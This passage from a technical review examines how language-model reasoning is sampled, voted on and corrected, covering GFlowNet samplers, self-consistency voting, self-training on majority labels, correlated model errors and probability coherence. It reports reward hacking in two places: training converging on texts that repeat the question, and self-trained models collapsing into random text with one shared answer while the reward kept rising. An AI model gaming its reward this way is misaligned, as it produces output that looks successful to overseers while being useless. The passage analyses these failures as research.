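The scorer was also unreliable on arithmetic. For the question 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it gave a log reward of −11.72 to a correct derivation and −2.39 to a text that repeated the question. The repetition's reward was therefore about 11,000 times as high, even though Hu and colleagues had put three worked examples in the scorer's prompt to improve its scoring. Training with PPO converged on such texts.

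Given these scores, a perfect sampler would also have returned the repetition about 11,000 times for every correct derivation. The trained sampler gave the correct derivation, so it cannot have matched the scorer's posterior closely, and this mismatch made it more accurate. Hu and colleagues attribute their method's robustness to matching the whole distribution rather than a single peak, but the likelier reason for its success is that the seeds led it to correct derivations and it seldom came across the high-scoring nonsense.

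Two further experiments test only search, because neither sums over explanations to reach an answer. In one, Hu and colleagues trained a sampler without labels to find sentences to which the scorer gave high probability. It found more probable sentences than beam search, a standard method that extends several candidates in parallel, and roughly equalled it when beam search had five times as many candidates. In the other, the sampler filled in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated the coherence of the results at 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting. But no pretrained model they tried gave high probabilities to plausible stories, so they first had to fine-tune the scorer on a large collection of stories. This outside data had therefore improved the posterior before the sampler searched it.

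### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In the most direct successor, *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions about images. They used the same joint probability to score explanations of up to about a thousand tokens. When the sampler explored freely, it drifted towards meaningless text with a high likelihood, much like the repeated sums in the earlier work. They had already fine-tuned the scorer on good explanations, and now added a reference explanation for each question, written by a stronger model such as GPT-4o. They discarded samples that scored too far below this reference.

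At test time, Sun and colleagues drew several explanations, got an answer from each and chose the answer with the highest estimated probability, adjusted for length. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved on its base model by 6.6%, and their 3-billion-parameter model by 13.9%. Both gains include what the models learned from the stronger model's explanations, so they don't show how much came from the posterior.

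*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to match a distribution, but uses a different reward. It multiplies the starting model's probability of a response by exp(βr), where r comes from checking the final answer and β sets how much that check counts. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probability as the prior and exp(βr) in place of the likelihood. Because the check adds information from outside the network, the bound on what the parameters alone can provide no longer applies during training.

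Zhu and colleagues compared their method, FlowRL, with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. Every method had access to the outcome check, so differences in their results should reflect the training objective. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. FlowRL's solutions also scored almost twice as high as PPO's for diversity, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

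A later experiment casts doubt on whether these gains come from accurate sampling. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate the sum of all the rewards, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. This follows the method of *Trajectory balance* (2022), which compares whole sequences rather than pairs of stopping points. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the extra network's output with random numbers, and average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. The paper also tested both versions on an artificial target with three separate peaks. After 500 training steps, both still produced almost uniform samples and had missed the peaks.

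Liu and colleagues estimate the denominator from the group of responses that training already generates for each question. Their version raised the average to 40.9% and trained stably on a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge. Accuracy on that model rose from 81.3% before training to 83.4%, compared with 82.4% with GRPO. So matching a reward distribution is feasible at a much larger scale than in 2023, but the benefits are modest when the starting model is already strong.

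These scores don't measure how closely a model's samples match the posterior, because a model can solve more problems while sampling its reasoning in the wrong proportions. Liu and colleagues prove that a loss of zero would give the right proportions, but they don't claim that training reaches zero. The proof also excludes length normalisation, which both methods use in practice to stop long responses from dominating the loss.

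*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) returns to the posterior over reasoning given an answer. It trains a separate model to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer. This inverse model then either scores candidate answers or supplies reasoning for fine-tuning the original model. Unlike training a sampler, fine-tuning changes the scorer itself. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar step on the film reviews. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labels and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20.

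### Scorer error and sampling error

The difference between improving a sampler and improving a scorer can be written as an equation. For any claim A, let P*(A) be the correct posterior probability, P_s(A) the exact posterior implied by the scorer's numbers, and Q(A) the probability that the sampler reports. Then

Q(A) − P*(A) = [P_s(A) − P*(A)] + [Q(A) − P_s(A)]

The first bracket is the scorer error, and the second is the sampling error. Training the sampler against a fixed scorer can change only the sampling error. A perfect sampler reduces that to zero, but all of the scorer error remains in the report.

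The two errors can have opposite signs, so a better sampler sometimes gives a worse report. The faulty sampler that came close to the truth about the one-tenth claim was a hypothetical example, and the arithmetic experiment seems to be a real one.

Sampling error arises partly from chance. If 75% of explanations in the posterior lead to a given answer, the share among ten draws has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Imperfect training is another cause. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet can draw too many samples from a region it has learned well and misrepresent other probable regions. The network may also be unable to express the right distribution. In the analysis of *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), this limitation largely determines the error that remains once training has nearly stopped making progress.

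Bengio, in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, suggests that the approximation error could approach zero as networks grow and train for longer, but this applies only to the sampling error. Hu and colleagues write that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, and so does not address hallucination or miscalibration.

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* is more optimistic about faulty scores. In drug design, estimates of how strongly a molecule binds to its target contain both systematic and random errors, and they leave out factors such as toxicity. A search for the single best score may therefore end with a useless molecule, whereas sampling in proportion to the score yields a varied set of candidates. This variety helps if a laboratory then tests the candidates, because the tests can show which scores were wrong. Without such tests, every candidate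 keeps the weight that the faulty score gave it, and a probability computed from those weights is just as wrong.

### A thousand rivals and a noisy scorer

Summing over many explanations might still cancel at least the random part of the scorer's error, depending on how the errors enter the sum.

Suppose that the true explanation has 1,000 equally good rivals and that its correct log-score is 10 nats above theirs. A nat is a unit on the scale of natural logarithms, so a lead of 10 nats means a score e¹⁰, or about 22,026, times as high. If each rival has a weight of 1, the posterior of the true explanation is

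22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000) = 0.957

If every log-score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, positive and negative errors are equally likely, but they do not cancel after exponentiating the log-scores to get weights. For example, if two rivals each have a weight of 1 and the errors raise one log-score by 2 and lower the other by 2, the weights become 7.39 and 0.14, for a total of about 7.5 instead of 2.

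Over the whole normal distribution, an error with standard deviation σ multiplies the average weight by e^(σ²/2), which is e² or 7.39 here. The rivals' total weight therefore grows from 1,000 to about 7,389. If the true explanation's own score happens to be accurate, its posterior falls to

22,026 / (22,026 + 7,389) = 0.749

If the true explanation's score is one standard deviation too low, its weight falls to 2,981 and its posterior probability to 0.287. The report then assigns most of the probability to the false explanations, even though every error was random and independent of the others.

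Adding more rivals would not solve this. With 1,000 of them, their total weight has a mean of 7,389 and a standard deviation of about 23% of that. With more rivals, the total would be more predictable but still about 7.39 times too high. Drawing more explanations from the sampler doesn't help either, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong posterior.

The result would be different if the true answer also had many explanations. With 1,000 similar explanations for each answer, the noise would inflate both totals by about the same factor and leave the odds between the answers nearly unchanged. Summing can therefore average out noise when both answers have many explanations, but not when a single good explanation is compared with many bad ones, such as one correct proof among a thousand flawed attempts.

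Scoring each explanation more than once reduces the noise. The average of four independent log-scores has a standard deviation of 1 rather than 2, so the rivals' total grows only by a factor of e^0.5, to about 1,649. If the true explanation's average score is accurate, its posterior recovers to 0.930. If that average is one standard deviation too low, the posterior is 0.831, compared with 0.287 when a single score is one standard deviation too low.

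GFlowNet training can do this averaging without a separate step. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) analyzes the case where the reward R for the same object varies each time training queries it. Because the loss is a squared difference between logarithms, the network minimizes it by fitting the average log reward. Given enough capacity and computation, it then samples objects in proportion to exp(average of log R), which doesn't vary from query to query.

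Averaging only reduces the noise if it is fresh each time. A fixed language model gives the same text the same probability on every pass, so scoring it four times in the same way repeats the same error four times. One would have to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of worked examples. Averaging would still not remove errors that persist across these variations. Hu and colleagues note that language models have a known tendency to give repetition a high likelihood, so the text that merely repeated 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 might well have kept its high score under every wording.

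## Voting over many sampled answers

A common way to average out a language model's mistakes is to have it work through the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This requires no trained sampler. Each attempt is a new random draw, unlike repeated scores of one fixed text, so at least some of the errors should cancel.

### Self-consistency as a sum over explanations

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method and called it self-consistency. They treat the chain of reasoning as an unobserved step between question and answer, much like an explanation. With x for the question, h for the chain and y for the answer, the probability that the network reaches y by any route is

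P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) × P(y | x, h)

The share of samples that end in y estimates this sum, and the vote returns the answer with the largest share. The estimate would stay approximate even with unlimited samples, because Wang and colleagues used sampling settings that favour probable tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% with a single answer built by always taking the most probable next token, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, voting raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. PaLM is out of date, but the reason for the gain still applies. An arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, so reasoning chains with unrelated slips rarely agree, while correct chains all reach the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even when a model is right only 30% of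 the time, the right answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are diverse.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each answer by the probability of its chain. Raw probabilities cut PaLM's score on GSM8K to 59.9%. They favour short chains and double-count probability, since chains the network writes more often already get more votes. Adjusting the probabilities for length gave 74.1%, about the same as plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong chains. Results with newer models are similar. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

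More samples reduce only the sampling error, so the vote eventually settles on whatever answer the network produces most often.

### How correlation limits an average

Suppose that n estimates each have variance s² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

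If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r is positive, the variance never falls below r × s². For example, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and r is 0.2, the average of a hundred estimates has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 1 point if they were independent. A million estimates would only reduce it to 4.5 points.

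The formula describes the spread of the estimates, so it doesn't capture any error they all share. If every estimate is ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high, however small its variance.

If a model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and its samples are independent, the majority of 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this result in 1785, with jurors in place of samples.

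Now suppose a shared misconception makes each sample right only 30% of the time on 30% of the questions, while each sample is right 73% of the time on the rest. The average accuracy of a sample is still 60%, but the vote is now much less accurate.

| Questions | Share of questions | Single sample right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception | 70% | 73% | almost 100% |
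| Shared misconception | 30% | 30% | almost 0% |
| All | 100% | 60% | about 70% |

Voting raises overall accuracy by ten points over a single sample. On the misconceptions, however, it lowers accuracy from three in ten to less than one in 50,000. It also removes the disagreement that might have warned a reader who saw only one or two samples.

In this example, the correlation between two samples' correctness is about 0.16, because both depend on whether the question carries the misconception. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, convert such a correlation r between n samples into an effective number of samples, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. The 101 samples here are equivalent to about six independent ones.

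The correlation alone doesn't determine whether voting eventually works. Suppose samples are right 51% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 96% of the time on the rest. The average is again 60%, and the correlation is almost as high, at 0.135. A vote of 101 samples on the harder questions is right only about 58% of the time, but with enough samples the vote becomes right on every question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, when there are two possible answers, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half as the number of voters grows. That limit is 30% in the misconception example and zero in this one.

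Bay and Yearick distinguish two limits. The effective number of samples limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's accuracy. The "modal ceiling", the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, limits the accuracy of a vote. They also found that repeated attempts at the same question are close to independent. Independent samples don't guarantee an accurate vote, because the distribution they are drawn from can peak at the wrong answer.

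Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, by drawing 64 answers to each question from each of two small, older models. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the individual questions. Many of those drops must be small, since accuracy on a question that the model got right one time in twenty can fall by at most five percentage points. Even in the group of questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

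Stronger models can show the same pattern. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) took a vote over three runs of Google's Gemini on questions about videos. The vote scored 77.4%, slightly lower than the 78.5% for a single call. The runs often shared a misreading, such as counting someone or something twice because it appeared in two shots.

### Outperforming the experts in the training data

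A network trained to imitate many people learns how often they choose each option in a given situation. Having it always pick the most common option amounts to taking a vote among those people, without anyone counting answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this can make a network better than any of the people it imitates.

Researchers trained three small networks on records of human chess games, one using only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks then played Stockfish, a chess program, at several strengths that the researchers had calibrated against human ratings. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a network choose its most probable move more often. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on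 players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

Low temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues prove, for an idealised case in which every expert contributes equally, that a network that reproduces the experts' mixture of choices earns the average of their results, which cannot exceed the best expert's. A network that picks the most common choice can do better than the best expert. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. The network then plays the best move every time because it is the most common. But if the 60% all make the same blunder, the network plays that blunder every time.

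The network therefore removed errors peculiar to individual players but kept weaknesses that most of them shared. This may explain the failure at 1500. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated player. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three rating limits.

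The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the games of many players together contain more information about good moves than any one player's games do. Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not show the network discovering ideas beyond human reach. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of gain "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalisation.

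Thousands of writers repeat the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. If a network learns the claim from their text and repeats it in most of its sampled answers, choosing the most common answer preserves the mistake.

### Training on the majority's answer

If a vote is usually better than a single answer, a model might improve by learning from its own votes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TTRL*, using test questions without the answer key. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a program took the most common answer as the label. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the label and 0 otherwise. Because the labels came from the model's own answers, they changed as the model learned.

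Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500 set. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before. On MATH-500, the results came close to those of training on the same questions with their true answers.

Part of this improvement may come from tidier answers rather than better mathematics. Before training, a smaller model from the same family scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 but 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering its score. After training, it answered 71.2% of the easiest problems correctly, and its answers to them were 73% shorter.

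At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that even when the label is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get a reward of zero. For example, if 17 of 100 answers share one wrong result, 5 are right, and the other 78 are scattered among other wrong results, the program wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly withholds a reward from the 5. It scores the other 78 correctly, but every answer it rewards is wrong. Training therefore suppresses the scattered errors, which are independent, and reinforces the shared one.

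GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so wrong answers are spread over fewer options. Across the six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison, the change in accuracy on GPQA ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, and all of these models' gains in mathematics were larger. The models may also have known too little science.

The data-processing inequality applies here too. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about whether an answer is correct than the answer itself does. Voting can therefore only help the model make better use of the information it already encodes.

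Longer training can make this method fail. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar procedure on larger collections of problems. On a hard set of about 17,400, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward shot up. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement. Early in training, the vote was worth trusting because many of the wrong answers disagreed with one another, but rewarding agreement removed that independence.

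Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage. Checking progress on a labelled set of 1% of the data showed when to stop training. Taking all the labels from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, although the original model's shared errors stayed in the labels. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, presumably because the majority answer was more often right on them.

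Two papers support the view that wrong majorities cause much of the trouble. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance collapsed when training used all majority labels but remained stable when the researchers masked the wrong ones. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

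Errors can also spread from one problem to another. In theory, training on a single problem strengthens its initial majority answer, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows that interactions between problems can drive the whole model towards collapse, though in some conditions they protect it. A model that trains on many problems at once may therefore get a problem wrong even if its initial majority answer was correct.

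### Agreement between different models

A vote among different models seems more promising, since their training data and designs differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models' mistakes differ too. They used multiple-choice results for 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

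On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than others. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Shared errors make voting less reliable because wrong votes that might otherwise be split among several options go to the same one and can help give it a majority.

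Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and good models will also appear to fail together wherever the answer key is wrong. So the excess agreement doesn't measure only misconceptions that the models acquired from similar training. Why a wrong option is tempting matters little for a vote, but errors in the key would make the models look worse than they are.

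Later studies suggest that shared errors remain common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge other models' answers and finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Adding another company's model to a panel may therefore contribute little independent evidence.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote lost partly because of this correlation and partly because it gave the weaker models as much say as the best one. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since if a question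 has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that agreement among different models can outperform process reward models, which are trained to grade individual steps of reasoning. It also defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model agrees on the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, because they look the same as unanimous correct answers.

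Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make errors more independent. Althoubi switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected about 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, which made agreement among the remaining wrong answers more misleading. This reduced accuracy less than one might expect, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

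### Finding the questions where the majority is wrong

Voting helps on questions where the model's most common answer is already correct, but makes error more certain on the others. Using it safely therefore requires knowing which questions are which. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish chance error, which comes from drawing too few samples, from bias, which occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong. More samples reduce the chance error, but identifying the bias is generally impossible without outside supervision.

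An outside check improves on majority voting only if it is right more often than the majority when the two disagree. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts "rescues", where an override replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and "regressions", where it does the reverse. On competition mathematics, overrides by a second model could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

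Even a fairly inaccurate check can help if used carefully. *Checking the Checkers* describes a tool-based check with a precision of only 25% to 39%, so most of the answers it approved were wrong. Training on votes weighted by this check still beat training on the plain majority for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse. In other work that the review covers, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random.

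Bayes' rule shows how a weak check can overturn a strong majority. Suppose a common misconception leads 70 of 100 samples to the same wrong answer, while the other 30 are right. A check passes the right answer with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, and errs independently on each sample. On average it passes 18 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so the right answer leads. If the same misconception affects the check, so that it passes both answers equally often, the wrong answer keeps its 70 to 30 lead. Comparing the answer with the network's answers to related questions might still reveal a contradiction, but sampling more answers to this question would not.

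## Correcting probabilities that contradict one another

If a scorer gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, we can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong without knowing whether the claim is true. A simple correction is guaranteed to reduce their total error. This somewhat supports the view that enforcing Bayesian structure removes a scorer's faults, although the guarantee is narrower than it sounds.

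### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with a true statement counting as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.7 for a true statement scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Penalizing forecasters by the square of the difference between forecast and outcome gives them a reason to report what they believe. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) imagine someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, announcing 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. A scoring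 rule is proper if forecasters always get their lowest expected penalty by announcing the probability they believe.

### A correction that helps in every possible world

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible worlds could produce all of them. Bruno de Finetti linked coherence to the squared penalty in 1974, and Predd and colleagues generalised the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. They proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible world, and that no set has a lower total penalty than a coherent set in every possible world. Pruss (2021) reports in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that later work extended the theorem to rules that don't simply add up a separate score for each event.

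For the pair above, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.6 for claim A and 0.4 for its negation. The table gives the summed squared error before and after the correction.

| | Scorer's pair: 0.7 and 0.5 | Corrected pair: 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The correction reduces the error by 0.02 whether or not A is true, which can be shown geometrically. With the probability of A on one axis and that of not-A on the other, the two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line between them. The shortest route from the scorer's pair, (0.7, 0.5), to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4). The summed squared error is the squared distance to the actual world. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the scorer's pair to either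 world equals the squared distance from the corrected pair to that world plus the squared distance between the two pairs. The correction therefore reduces the error by exactly 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

With other constraints, the error can fall by more than the squared distance moved. Predd and colleagues consider a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent forecast, which is a squared distance of 0.08 away, gives both events 0.75. The error falls by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

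The guarantee applies to the total error, so the error of an individual probability can still rise. In the first example both probabilities fall by 0.1, including that of whichever statement is true. If A is true, the squared error on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error on not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A user who asked only about A would then get a worse answer.

### Why the gain adds no information

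The correction improves the Brier score without any new observation. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information a report can carry about the truth. The Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities express that information, and the correction can improve this. The corrected pair is a fixed function of the original pair, so it can't carry more information about A. It may carry less, because other pairs, such as 0.9 and 0.7, would also become 0.6 and 0.4. The gain of 0.02 is the same whether A is true or false, so it gives no reason to favour either.

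We can split the scorer's error into a part that the correction removes and a part that it leaves alone. Suppose the correct probability of A is 0.2, so the correct pair is (0.2, 0.8). The scorer's pair of (0.7, 0.5) then has errors of +0.5 and −0.3, which we can write as

(+0.5, −0.3) = (+0.1, +0.1) + (+0.4, −0.4)

The correction removes all of the first part, which moves the pair off the line of coherent probabilities, but none of the second, which moves the pair along that line. The squares of the components add up to 0.02 for the first part and 0.32 for the second.

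If a scorer's errors lie entirely along the line, its probabilities are already coherent, so the correction doesn't improve them. For example, the network that gives a probability of 0.6 to the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains might give its negation 0.4. These add up to 1, so the correction leaves them unchanged. Their summed squared error stays at 0.72, compared with 0.005 for a report of 0.05 and 0.95.

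### Consistency checks on forecasters

In practice, incoherence might still be a useful sign of inaccuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks on groups of logically related questions about future events. They took some questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. A language model combined these into groups, such as whether one event will happen, whether another will, and whether both will. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

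To put the checks on a common scale, they measured how much money a trader could make from the contradictions. The forecaster's probabilities serve as opening prices in a market that adjusts to each trade, and the violation is the largest profit a trader can guarantee whatever happens. If p is the probability of a claim and q that of its negation, the violation is

−2 log [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

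The violation is zero when p + q = 1. It is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check, when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.043 when they are 0.7 and 0.5. Contradictions near certainty produce larger violations. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their violation is more than five times as large.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. The table gives the correlation between violation size and Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

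| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets. The expected evidence check, which is closest to averaging over explanations, predicted it poorly by this measure. Under a second measure, based on statistical noise, its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 on the market questions. These figures come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which used the same underlying model. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't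 show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

They tested that separately by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. For each question, a program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts for all of them and replaced the original forecast with the one a profit-seeking trader would have set. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks, nor more accurate.

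This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over the group of questions but not a better answer to the original one. The guaranteed gain is also small, because it depends on the square of the contradiction's size. Correcting 0.5 and 0.6 lowers the average squared error of the two forecasts by only 0.0025, which would be hard to detect in a Brier score of around 0.2. The corrected forecasts can also still contradict one another if a program adjusts each question separately. If three successive rewordings get forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each of the first two with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

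### Incoherence in newer models

Contradictions between language models' probabilities remain common in 2026. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against a forecaster whatever happens, and one exists if and only if the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent. One model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

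Their measure of incoherence is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. It equals the smallest distance d for which moving each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

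Averaging repeated answers barely reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across all five attempts. Asking about all 14 ranges in a single prompt reduced it to about the level of rounding error. But a model that sees every question at once can make its probabilities consistent without making them more accurate. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a phone battery being at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

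A model can pass one test of coherence and fail another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, but it failed 29% of the tests of whether probabilities moved in the right direction as a quantity increased. Incoherence also depends on how the probability is obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation error for Qwen3.8-27B of 0.293 when the probability comes from the model's first output token, but 0.122 when the model states it in words.

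A study by Potash (2026), *Latent Coherence*, comes closest to the question of whether a posterior over explanations improves on a direct answer. In one example, several sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. A possible explanation for one newspaper's report is that the newspaper is careful, and the alternative is that it is careless. The model estimates the probability of closure directly, and in separate conversations it estimates the probability of each explanation and the probability of closure given each. The correct figures satisfy

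0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful, and 0.307 is the probability that the plant will close. Across seven models, the average log-odds gap between the direct answer and the answer built from the parts ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a probability of one half, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

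Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it. Gemini's persistent gap was more than twice as large as GLM's, although these estimates are fairly uncertain because they rest on only 83 cases. The size and direction of Gemini's persistent gap varied from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

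### Finding the faulty score

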